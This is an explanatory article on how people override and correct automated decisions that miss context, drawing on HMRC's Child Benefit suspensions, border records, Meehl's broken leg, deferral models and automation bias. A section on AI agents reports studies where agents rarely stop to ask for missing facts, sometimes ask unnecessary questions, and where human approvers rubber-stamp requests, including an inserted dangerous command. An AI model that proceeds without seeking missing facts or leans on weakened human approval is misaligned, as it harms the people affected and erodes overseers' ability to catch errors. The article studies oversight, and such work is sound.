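# Human override and feedback channels for correcting context errors in automated decisions

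## How automated decisions miss context and where people can correct them

Human override and feedback channels let people correct decisions that software has made about someone. Public agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, banks use it to turn down loans, and hospitals use it to warn doctors about a prescription. An *automated decision* is an outcome for a person or a case that software produces, or that staff adopt from software with little scrutiny. Some of these decisions are wrong because a fact about the person was missing, misread or out of date, though often somebody knows the fact. A *reviewer* is a person who can confirm, change or reverse the decision. An *override* happens when a reviewer departs from the software's output before it takes effect. A *feedback channel* is any route by which overrides, appeals, complaints or comments reach those who can change the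 system. The *controller* is the organisation that chooses how to use the system and answers for its decisions.

### A suspended payment in Belfast

In May 2025, a mother living in Belfast took a short holiday in Italy, where she comes from. She flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin Airport, the island's busiest, which is less than two hours from Belfast by bus. That autumn, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to say that it had no record of her return. It had stopped her Child Benefit payments. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) reports her case and calls her Maria.

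Nobody checks passports at the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had a record of Maria leaving the UK but none of her return. HMRC, the tax authority, sent her a 12-page form and asked for three months of bank statements, letters from her son's school and hospital records. Maria pointed out that her tax records would show she worked full-time. Her son had not travelled with her and had 98% attendance at school. The staff she reached told her they had no authority to waive the documents.

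The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, explains how such letters came about. The Home Office matched Child Benefit records against airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived, so in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked each claimant against PAYE, the payroll tax system. This removed 12% of the matches. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the wider rollout from August 2025. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

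By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. As of April 2026 it had found 38% of them ineligible, while 59% had either proved eligible or dropped out because of payroll checks. A few of that 59% may have been ineligible, since HMRC had by then begun to accept a telephone call as proof. Even so, HMRC had stopped payments to many people who were entitled to them.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that the suspensions were not automated decision-making, because staff made each one by hand and followed guidance. But once the payroll check had been dropped, the official who stopped a payment had little evidence of where the claimant lived except the match. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.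 The suspensions were automated decisions by that standard and by the definition given above.

### What counts as a context error

Maria's suspension was a *context error*, meaning a wrong decision made because the system lacked relevant information about the circumstances, misread it, or used it after it was out of date. Three other kinds of failure resemble context errors, and the boundaries are not always clear.

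A random error, such as a mistyped digit or a file lost in transfer, has no cause in the person's situation and could happen to anyone. Simon Pilbrow's case may be an example. According to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, he took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flew out of Heathrow and back into Heathrow, and still received a letter about a missing return. No land border explains the missing record, which may simply have been lost at random. The decision was still wrong because it lacked a fact he could supply, so a reviewer should treat him exactly as she would treat Maria. HMRC can use Maria's route to identify other families to look for, but it can learn very little from Pilbrow's until someone works out what the lost records have in common.

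More facts do not help when a controller correctly applies a bad policy. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid and chased some of them for debts because its own guidance was flawed. An official who followed that guidance could have made the wrong decision even with a complete file.

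The British school grades of 2020 are harder to classify. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm that standardised grades by each school's past results, and that about 40% of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. A gifted student at a school with a poor record seems to have suffered from a context error, because the formula gave too little weight to what her teachers knew about her. Yet Ofqual intended the formula to tie grades to the school's history. If the controller meant a fact not to count, leaving it out is a policy choice, and a reviewer who supplies the fact is disputing that policy.

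An error can be both a context error and an instance of bias, which concerns who the errors affect. The matching was more likely to flag eligible claimants in Northern Ireland than elsewhere, and this disparity between groups was caused by a circumstance missing from the data. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it first excluded all Northern Ireland claimants. In April it brought back those who travelled to places other than Ireland, because their rate of ineligible claims was comparable with that of the rest of the United Kingdom. This suggests that the problem was with particular routes rather than the whole region. Comparing error rates between regions would have revealed the disparity but not its cause.

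Context errors come in four kinds:

1. The fact was never collected. The first rollout used flight data only, so a parent who flew abroad and came home by ferry could look like an emigrant.
2. The fact was on record, but the system misread it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* Benefit tells of a mother whom the data showed taking a flight while she was in hospital with sepsis, because airlines send passenger details before anyone boards.
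3. The world changed after somebody wrote the rule. A hospital alert can go wrong when the hospital adopts a new code and nobody updates the alert, one of the frequent causes of malfunction that Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, identified.
4. The same words, image or record mean something else in their setting. A flight from England to Dublin normally takes a person out of the country, but it took Mark Toal, a health worker in Belfast, most of the way home.

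One case can involve more than one fault. Toal's flight was in 2022. The pilot scheme covered only the previous 12 months and would have missed it, but the rollout covered five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the letters had started to go out. The longer window also made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child who had not yet been born when the parent was away.

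### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a missing fact in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Based on his past behaviour, Professor Glotz has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly set the statistics aside and put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted the example but still preferred statistical prediction for most purposes. Recht (2025) reviews the later evidence in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A review from 2000 compared experts with mechanical rules on 136 predictions. The rules were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them and about as accurate as the experts in 48%. The experts were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%.

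Recht thinks this result follows almost from how the contest is set up. If 90% of people with identical recorded data have the same outcome, predicting that outcome for all of them is right 90% of the time. No other method that uses the same data can do better on average, because any other prediction for someone in that group has only a 10% chance of being right. The argument holds only if the future resembles the past, predictions are judged on average accuracy, and the human and the formula have the same information. A broken leg matters because it removes the last condition. The human then has *private information*, a relevant fact that the system lacks.

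Meehl warned that people see broken legs too often, and the extra overrides can quickly lose more correct predictions than they gain. In a made-up example, the formula predicts on each of 100 Fridays that Glotz will go to the cinema, and it is right 90 times. Two of its ten misses are due to a broken leg. Someone who overrides it on only those two Fridays is right 92 times. Someone who also overrides it on ten other Fridays, because Glotz had a cough or seemed out of sorts, loses about nine correct predictions and gains about one. That person catches both broken legs but is right only about 84 times, fewer than the formula alone.

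The kind of fact a reviewer acts on matters a good deal. Current wages on a British payroll are fairly strong grounds for overriding an automated finding that a claimant has left the country, since they bear directly on the question and another official can look them up. They are not conclusive, because HMRC's experienced staff had to allow for gaps in pay, occupational pensions and employers who might have sent the claimant abroad, so HMRC did not trust beginners with the check.

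### From override to repair

An override is the earliest correction and the only one that spares the person the harm altogether. The EDPS calls oversight at this stage the most consequential for much the same reason. The payroll check in the pilot worked this way, and the people it removed kept receiving their money and were not sent a letter. But an override cannot help anyone whose case no reviewer sees. It also fails when the reviewer has no more information than the software, or has more but accepts the output anyway, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

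*Reversal* changes a decision after it has taken effect, usually on appeal or complaint. It adds the knowledge of the person affected, since a payroll record doesn't show a night in hospital or a cheap flight followed by a bus. But the correction comes late, and the person must know there is something to contest. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a border information system called Helios, and wrong records in it led officers to hold people for additional checks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*, none of those travellers complained to the Home Office, possibly because nobody had told them the real reason for the checks.

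*Monitoring* means regularly examining many decisions for signs of error. It does not depend on anyone complaining, and it reveals patterns that no single file shows. One missing return through Dublin could be a lost record, but hundreds among Northern Irish families point to the land border. HMRC had such a signal in its phone calls. Weekly calls from claimants rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% a fortnight later, and HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so a team watching only those would have missed the problem.

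Monitoring alone does not get anyone paid. It has to be followed by *escalation*, which means passing the case or the pattern to someone with more authority to act than the person who found it. The staff who heard Maria's evidence could not act on it, but HMRC as an organisation could. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries, which protected people still in the queue. It might have stopped sooner if it had made one senior official answerable for the operation, which its internal auditors found it had not done.

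Repair then changes the data, the rule or the procedure, so it also affects people who have not yet entered the system. For the second rollout, HMRC added ferry and rail crossings, moved the payroll check back to the start and gave claimants at least a month to reply before it suspended anything. The repair is probably incomplete, because HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland, but Maria flew from Belfast to Italy, and the land border still produces no record. The payroll check should now clear her because she earns wages. A self-employed parent on the same route has no payroll record and may still get a letter, but would have time to answer it.

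### Correcting a case and correcting the system

People can correct a single case, which changes the outcome for one person, or correct whatever in the system produces the outcomes, which changes later decisions. Either can happen without the other. For example, a border officer who lets a traveller through after extra checks has corrected the case, but the traveller can be stopped again on the next trip if the wrong record remains.

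Under the Home Office's old border system, a dedicated team corrected incorrect records in real time. Helios users could not amend a record and had to report it to the owner of the source data, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The Home Office had built no dedicated channel for these reports and had told staff to leave personal information out of them, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the means to help. A temporary channel opened in October 2025. By the following March, officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents through it, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been deleted. Deleting a record does more than correct a single decision, because it keeps the error out of later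 decisions about that person, but it does not fix whatever let the incorrect record in.

Correcting a system does not correct the decisions it has already made. When HMRC brought the payroll check back, its staff also had to run it on the open enquiries, and by mid-November they had restored 5,327 payments this way. The Public Accounts Committee heard that finding all the affected carers will take about two years because the department must go through 200,000 cases.

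### An invented agency

This example uses a hypothetical benefits agency and invented figures to compare which errors each channel can correct. The agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year, and for simplicity we assume that every wrong decision is a context error.

| Decision | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 79,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Refusal | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
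| All | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

The agency's decisions are right 97% of the time overall, but one in ten of its refusals is wrong, compared with one in 80 of its grants. Appeals against refusals can correct at most the 2,000 wrongful ones. The 1,000 people with wrongful grants have no reason to appeal and may not know about the mistake until the agency asks for the money back, so reviewers and monitoring have to find these cases.

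Meehl's warning applies here too. When 10% of refusals are wrong, a reviewer who overturns one on a hunch that is no better than chance will be wrong nine times in ten. If a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant do equal harm, she needs a fact that raises the chance that the refusal is wrong from 10% to above 50%. If the agency thinks refusing someone in need is three times as bad as paying someone who does not qualify, anything above 25% is enough.

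## Choosing which decisions a person sees before they take effect

A reviewer can act on a fact about an applicant only if she sees the case in time. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers can look at 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions a year. The agency can issue each decision without review, hold it until a reviewer has seen it, or issue it at once and review it afterwards.

### Sorting decisions by the harm a mistake would do

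A severe mistake matters most when the agency cannot undo it. If the agency wrongly refuses help with rent, it can pay the arrears six months later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat. If it wrongly grants the help, it can stop paying, although the tenant may then owe the agency money. Reviewing refusals is therefore a better use of reviewers' time than reviewing grants.

Some decisions are too urgent to review beforehand. Someone who applies for an emergency payment on a Friday may have nothing to eat by Monday, so the agency should pay first and check afterwards. The agency can usually review a decision to suspend an existing payment before it takes effect, because a few weeks' delay costs the agency a little money and does the claimant no harm. HMRC accepted that cost in its second rollout by giving claimants a month to reply.

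The agency should also ask whether the record is likely to lack something important. Software can work out from a date of birth whether an applicant has reached pension age, and a reviewer looking at the same date has little to add. But the record often lacks the facts needed to tell whether a claimant still lives in the country, or will earn as much next month as this month.

The agency might sort some of its decisions like this:

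| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the agency undo it? | Can it wait? | Missing facts | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly increase in a payment | Small | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Automatic |
| Refusal because of income | Large | Partly | A few days | Likely | Review before |
| Suspension for living abroad | Large | Partly | Usually | Likely | Review before |
| Grant of an emergency payment | Small | Mostly | No | Likely | Pay, then review |

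This still leaves too much work. Refusals alone come to 20,000 a year, four times what the reviewers can handle.

### When a review is worth its cost

Within a category, the agency can compare the expected cost of leaving a case to the software with the expected cost of sending it to a person. It should send the case when

*expected loss with the software > expected loss with the reviewer + cost of the review*

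The expected loss is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it would do. The reviewer's chance of error should reflect any extra facts she can obtain, for example by phoning the applicant. The burden of the review includes her time and any harm from the delay.

Suppose every wrong decision does £1,000 of harm, a review costs £30, and a reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong. The expected loss from sending a case to her is £80, which is £50 from her errors plus £30 for the review. The agency should therefore send her any decision with more than an 8% chance of being wrong, because the software's expected loss is then above £80. An average refusal, at 10%, is above this threshold, and an average grant is far below it.

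*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same condition to software that pays to consult experts, treating a query as worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. An older approach, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces to Chow's 1970 work, assumes a fixed cost for handing over a case. If that cost covers just the £30 of reviewer time, the software should decide alone only when it is at least 97% confident. If it also covers the reviewer's own mistakes, the threshold falls to 92%.

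These thresholds work only if the confidence score is *calibrated*, meaning the software is right in 92% of the cases it scores at 92%. Even then, more than 5,000 cases may pass the test. The agency should rank them by how much it expects each review to save and start at the top.

### Learning to defer

The routing rule needs error rates for the software and the reviewer, and both vary from case to case. In *learning to defer*, software learns from past cases where it and a person each tend to go wrong, and uses this to choose between its own answer and the person's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their best models were more accurate than both the human decision-maker and an ordinary model working alone.

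Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train a model to choose which cases to send to an expert. Each training example contains the record, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model can give any of the usual answers or an extra one, "send this to the expert". The training loss rewards it for putting probability on the correct answer and, when the expert was right, on the extra answer too. The model therefore learns to refer the kinds of case on which the expert does better. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that minimised this loss perfectly would defer exactly when the expert was at least as likely to be right as the model.

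A simpler method trains the software alone, estimates the expert's accuracy separately and gives each case to whichever has the higher score. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which this method fails. It has two groups of cases, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If the model is trained together with its routing rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the model can be fitted to the smaller one. The argument is sound, but an agency that can review only 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions could not send the larger group to experts. The training has to include a realistic cost of review, which Mozannar and Sontag's method allows.

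Data may be a bigger obstacle. The agency needs past cases for which it knows both what a reviewer decided and what the right decision was. Once the system is running, the agency may see only the result of the route each case took, a situation that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* calls bandit feedback. If nobody reviews a wrongful refusal and the applicant does not appeal, the agency will probably record it as correct, and a model trained on that record will learn to repeat the mistake with confidence.

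Later research has made the method more flexible. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with choosing among several experts, which would suit an agency that has a specialist in self-employment. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) compares routing methods with sending cases to the expert at random, which helps test whether a complicated method is worth having. If the agency's reviewers judge 95% of refusals correctly and the software judges 90% correctly, sending the reviewers a random quarter of refusals would raise accuracy to 91.25%, and a trained router should do better than that.

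### Two applicants with the same record

Suppose the agency refuses applicants whose regular income is above £1,500 a month. Alice's and Ben's records both show £1,800 received last month. Alice earns that every month. Ben has no regular income, and his £1,800 was a single payment from a former employer who had underpaid him. The agency should refuse Alice and pay Ben.

The software cannot tell Alice and Ben apart. If 96 out of 100 applicants with this record really are over the limit, a well-calibrated system will refuse both with 96% confidence. That confidence is accurate, even though Ben is one of the four who are not over the limit. With a threshold of 92%, the agency would issue both refusals automatically. Raising the threshold to 97% would send Ben's case to a reviewer, but also the cases of Alice and everyone else with the same record.

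Learning to defer has the same limit because the routing also depends on the record. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that an expert may have information the model lacks, and they say the hard part is deciding when to defer without it. The software might learn that reviewers do well with applicants who have received one large payment and refer all of them, but it still could not distinguish Ben from the rest of that group.

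Scores can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models to predict admission to a selective American university, using the same kinds of information but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The university did not use the scores to decide which applicants a person would review. But if an agency reviewed only the cases nearest the borderline, which model it installed might determine many of the cases it reviewed.

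Some methods try to account for facts missing from the model's data. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) reports an experiment with data from an infant health programme in which the researchers hid one variable from a model that recommended treatments. Ordinary uncertainty measures identified unfamiliar cases but did not account for the hidden variable. Methods that accounted for both were best at choosing which recommendations to defer. But someone has to judge how strongly a hidden fact might matter, and two people with identical records still get identical treatment.

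Sometimes a relevant fact is in the file but the model doesn't use it. Ben's bank statements, for example, might show only one payment from an employer all year. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studied software that shows a decision-maker the most surprising facts about each case. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. The simulated decision-maker was a mathematical model, so real reviewers may gain less. Highlighting also cannot help when the relevant fact is missing from the file.

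### Signals from outside the model

The easiest way to find applicants whose records mislead the software is to ask them. Suppose the application form has a box to tick if any income was a one-off payment, and the software wrongly refuses four of every 100 applicants with the same record. If half of those four tick the box, and 2% of the other 96 do too, about four people will have ticked it, two of whom were wrongly refused. A tick therefore raises the chance of an error from 4% to about 51%. An unticked box is much less useful as reassurance, because the other two wrongly refused applicants still go unnoticed.

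*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of how well AI agents obtain facts from people, values a missing fact by how much it would improve the decision. Some of the test's hidden facts reveal something about the situation but don't change the right choice. If the agency only needs to know whether Ben will be paid again, the name of his former employer would be one of these.

Conflicting documents are another reason to involve a person. The EDPS cites income records that disagree with what an applicant declared, and warns against assuming that software will refer such cases to a person unless someone has designed it to. Agreement between documents is weaker evidence when both come from the same source, because both may repeat the same mistake.

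After a policy change, the software may keep applying the old rule without signalling any uncertainty. The agency knows the date of the change and can send every affected case to a reviewer for the first few weeks. This works only if someone recognises that a change has happened. HMRC recognised it too late when the period covered by its travel history data grew.

New types of cases need similar treatment. If the agency tested its software on employees and then opened the benefit to freelance workers, a high confidence score for a freelancer would be very little evidence that the decision was correct. Staff can keep a list of the groups the tests covered and review early cases from any other group.

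Each of these signals depends on someone having expected the problem, so the agency should also review a small random sample of the cases that nothing else has flagged.

Some evidence suggests that people already rely on information from outside the model. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a student advising programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm supported the advisers. The researchers who ran the trial estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm did not have.

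### How to use 5,000 reviews

The agency could spend all 5,000 reviews on the decisions in which the software has least confidence. If 6% of those are context errors, reviewers would see 300 of the year's 3,000 wrong decisions. If the agency instead reviewed decisions about people who have reported a change of circumstances, and 20% of those were wrong, the same number of reviews would reach 1,000 errors. Both rates are assumptions, and a real agency would have to measure them with a trial.

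| How the agency chooses 5,000 cases | Share wrong | Errors reached |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | 3% | 150 |
| Lowest confidence | 6% (assumed) | 300 |
| At random from refusals | 10% | 500 |
| Reported change of circumstances | 20% (assumed) | 1,000 |

On these figures, choosing cases by confidence does worse than picking refusals at random, because the ranking also includes grants, which are usually right. Ranking only the refusals should do better than chance if the score is somewhat related to context errors. The 6% group also fails the earlier cost test, since its expected loss is £60 a case and a review is worthwhile only above £80.

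Choosing cases by reported changes disadvantages people who do not know that they should report anything. The agency could set aside 500 of the 5,000 reviews for a random sample of everyone else. In one year, it would find about ten errors in the sample and miss about 100 among the reported changes, but without the sample it would have little idea of what its other signals miss.

### AI agents that stop to ask

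Much of the recent evidence on software that consults people comes from *AI agents*, programs that use a language model to take actions such as editing files or sending messages. An agent can stop partway through a task and ask for a fact it lacks. Most of these studies are about programming, where mistakes are usually easier to undo than wrongly refusing someone a benefit.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9%. The agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used its own model to classify the sessions and acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at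 the wrong moments.

In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some may have been providing facts the agent should have asked for.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, gives a less favourable picture. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them, and about 69% of the sessions involved Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted. Objecting after the fact may be tolerable in programming, where a user can discard bad code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8%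 of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible.

Usage data cannot show how many questions an agent should have asked. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing three to five essential facts, or making them unclear, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for a count of "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining quick. The agents could ask a simulated person for help, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear facts.

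Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. It asked about 61% of the missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%, and its success rate fell from 86% to 5%. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. These were leading models in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The fall was this large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only about one attempt in seven. But many real decisions also work this way, such as a benefits claim that can fail because of a single missing fact.

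Trinh and colleagues also found that agents discover many gaps only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the data, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agency that chooses cases for review only when an application arrives could miss conflicts that emerge later, so its software needs a way to refer a case to a person partway through. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its improvement on one kind of task carried over to the other.

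Stopping is safer when the software cannot restart itself. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory. If the agent detects a possible safety problem, it must stop, notify the operator and wait for permission to continue. In one session, it stopped because of an electrical leakage and resumed only after the operator judged the leakage acceptable.

Frequent approval requests can make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to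 support replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Cursor, which sells a rival programming tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its automated-review mode interrupt the user at least once.

If benefits reviewers respond the same way, the 5% error rate in the routing calculation will rise as the agency sends them more cases. Adding a thousand weak cases to the queue could then make reviewers worse at spotting someone like Ben.

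## Giving reviewers the means to override

Sending Ben's case to a reviewer helps him only if she can find out about the payment from his former employer, has time to do so, and can then reverse the refusal without getting into trouble. Organisations often appoint a reviewer without meeting all of these conditions. The EDPS paper of September 2025 collects such cases and rejects twelve common assumptions about human oversight.

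### The assumptions the EDPS rejects

Two of the assumptions are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets anything else. Seven are about people and systems working together. Organisations assume that automation does not influence human judgement, that a supervised decision is not automated, and that the supervisor has the authority to decide and a working way to override. They also assume that people and machines do better in combination, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The last three are about the reviewers, who are assumed to know what to do, be able to do it and have the right intentions.

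From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that benefit claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The EDPS says that staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but that performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. It treats this as a failure of intentions. Management set the targets, so changing them would probably have helped more than looking for more conscientious staff.

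The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to depart from the output, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation checking its own arrangements needs conditions it can look for in its records. Authority, outside facts, time, competence and protection from blame are easier to check this way.

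### How a missing condition shows in the records

A reviewer has authority if her decision stands without a manager's permission. When she lacks it, the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers do not follow, is likely to be near zero. The rate needs to be compared with the number of errors to expect. If the invented agency's reviewers look at 5,000 randomly chosen refusals, about 500 will be wrong. If they override only ten, at least 490 wrongful refusals have passed through review. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. Whether they should have departed from it more often depends on how often it was wrong. Comparing offices can help explain a low rate. If one office overrides 6% of refusals and another with similar applicants overrides none, the second may have a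 manager like those in Poland.

The case log should record which documents a reviewer opened and whom she phoned, because these show whether she had access to outside facts. If she opened only the summary screen, she checked the software's answer against its own data and would probably refuse Ben too. HMRC's officials were in much the same position after the payroll check moved to the end of the process. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers a confidence score and a rationale for each output, but neither would show them where Ben's £1,800 came from.

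The time a review needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. The agency can work out a minimum by timing the steps. If opening and reading a bank statement takes three minutes, a reviewer who approves a refusal after 20 seconds has not read it. Batches of approvals within the same minute, or reviews that get shorter as a monthly deadline approaches, suggest that reviewers are rushing because of their workload or a target.

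Above that minimum, the time a reviewer spends is a poor guide to the quality of the review. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although a regression that controlled for other differences linked more time to better results.

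A reviewer's competence has to match the type of error. In the same experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A benefits reviewer might correct many typing mistakes and miss every misapplied rule, and her overall override rate would not reveal the problem. The agency can check for this by breaking overrides down by type of error or by slipping closed cases with known correct outcomes into her workload. The EDPS describes a similar method in X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. It also cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training were less prone to automation bias.

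Protection from blame is harder to see in the reviewers' own records, so the agency should look at what managers do after a mistake. If managers audit only overrides, or if appraisals mention only the errors a reviewer made by overriding the software, staff will learn that agreeing is safer. A fall in overrides after a manager criticises someone for one also suggests that staff fear blame. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats and recommends investigating the whole process when something goes wrong, including how many alerts the reviewers had to handle.

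These protections do not guarantee that reviewers will use their freedom well. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS also recommends stable contracts, regular external audits, rotation of people in supervisory roles, and a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision or decide without knowing it. Independent decisions should better protect against both reviewers making the same mistake, but an agency with capacity for 5,000 reviews could cover only 2,500 cases this way. The EDPS calls for standard measures of whether oversight works and says that oversight cannot fix a fundamentally flawed system.

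### Automation bias

Even with all the means to override, a reviewer may accept a wrong output despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of this automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were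 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the two figures overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may also have raised the higher figure.

Other experiments have found a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found clear automation bias at a rate of about 7%, and participants generally did better with AI than without it. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

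Asking reviewers how much they trust the software is a weak check. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, found that they reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Reviewers' general attitudes to AI may be more informative. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Offering a bonus to the best performers made no clear difference.

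The bias is particularly harmful with context errors, where the reviewer may have information the software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. A reviewer with this bias would override too rarely when they had important information, such as a broken leg, and too often when they had minor information, such as a cough.

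### When departing from a recommendation is costly

A reviewer can also be sure that the software is wrong and follow it anyway, because she faces worse consequences for a mistake she makes alone than for one she shares with the software. Unlike automation bias, which distorts her beliefs, this problem comes from her incentives.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. In Kentucky, judges decided by phone, usually within minutes, whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. A court officer could tell them whether a points-based tool rated the risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The tool calculated risk as before, and to override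 the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason as short as "flight risk".

Decisions not to require money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. If the recommendation had only informed judges, it should have changed almost nothing, because they had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Some of the rise came from judges who had not previously considered the risk level. After allowing for them, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

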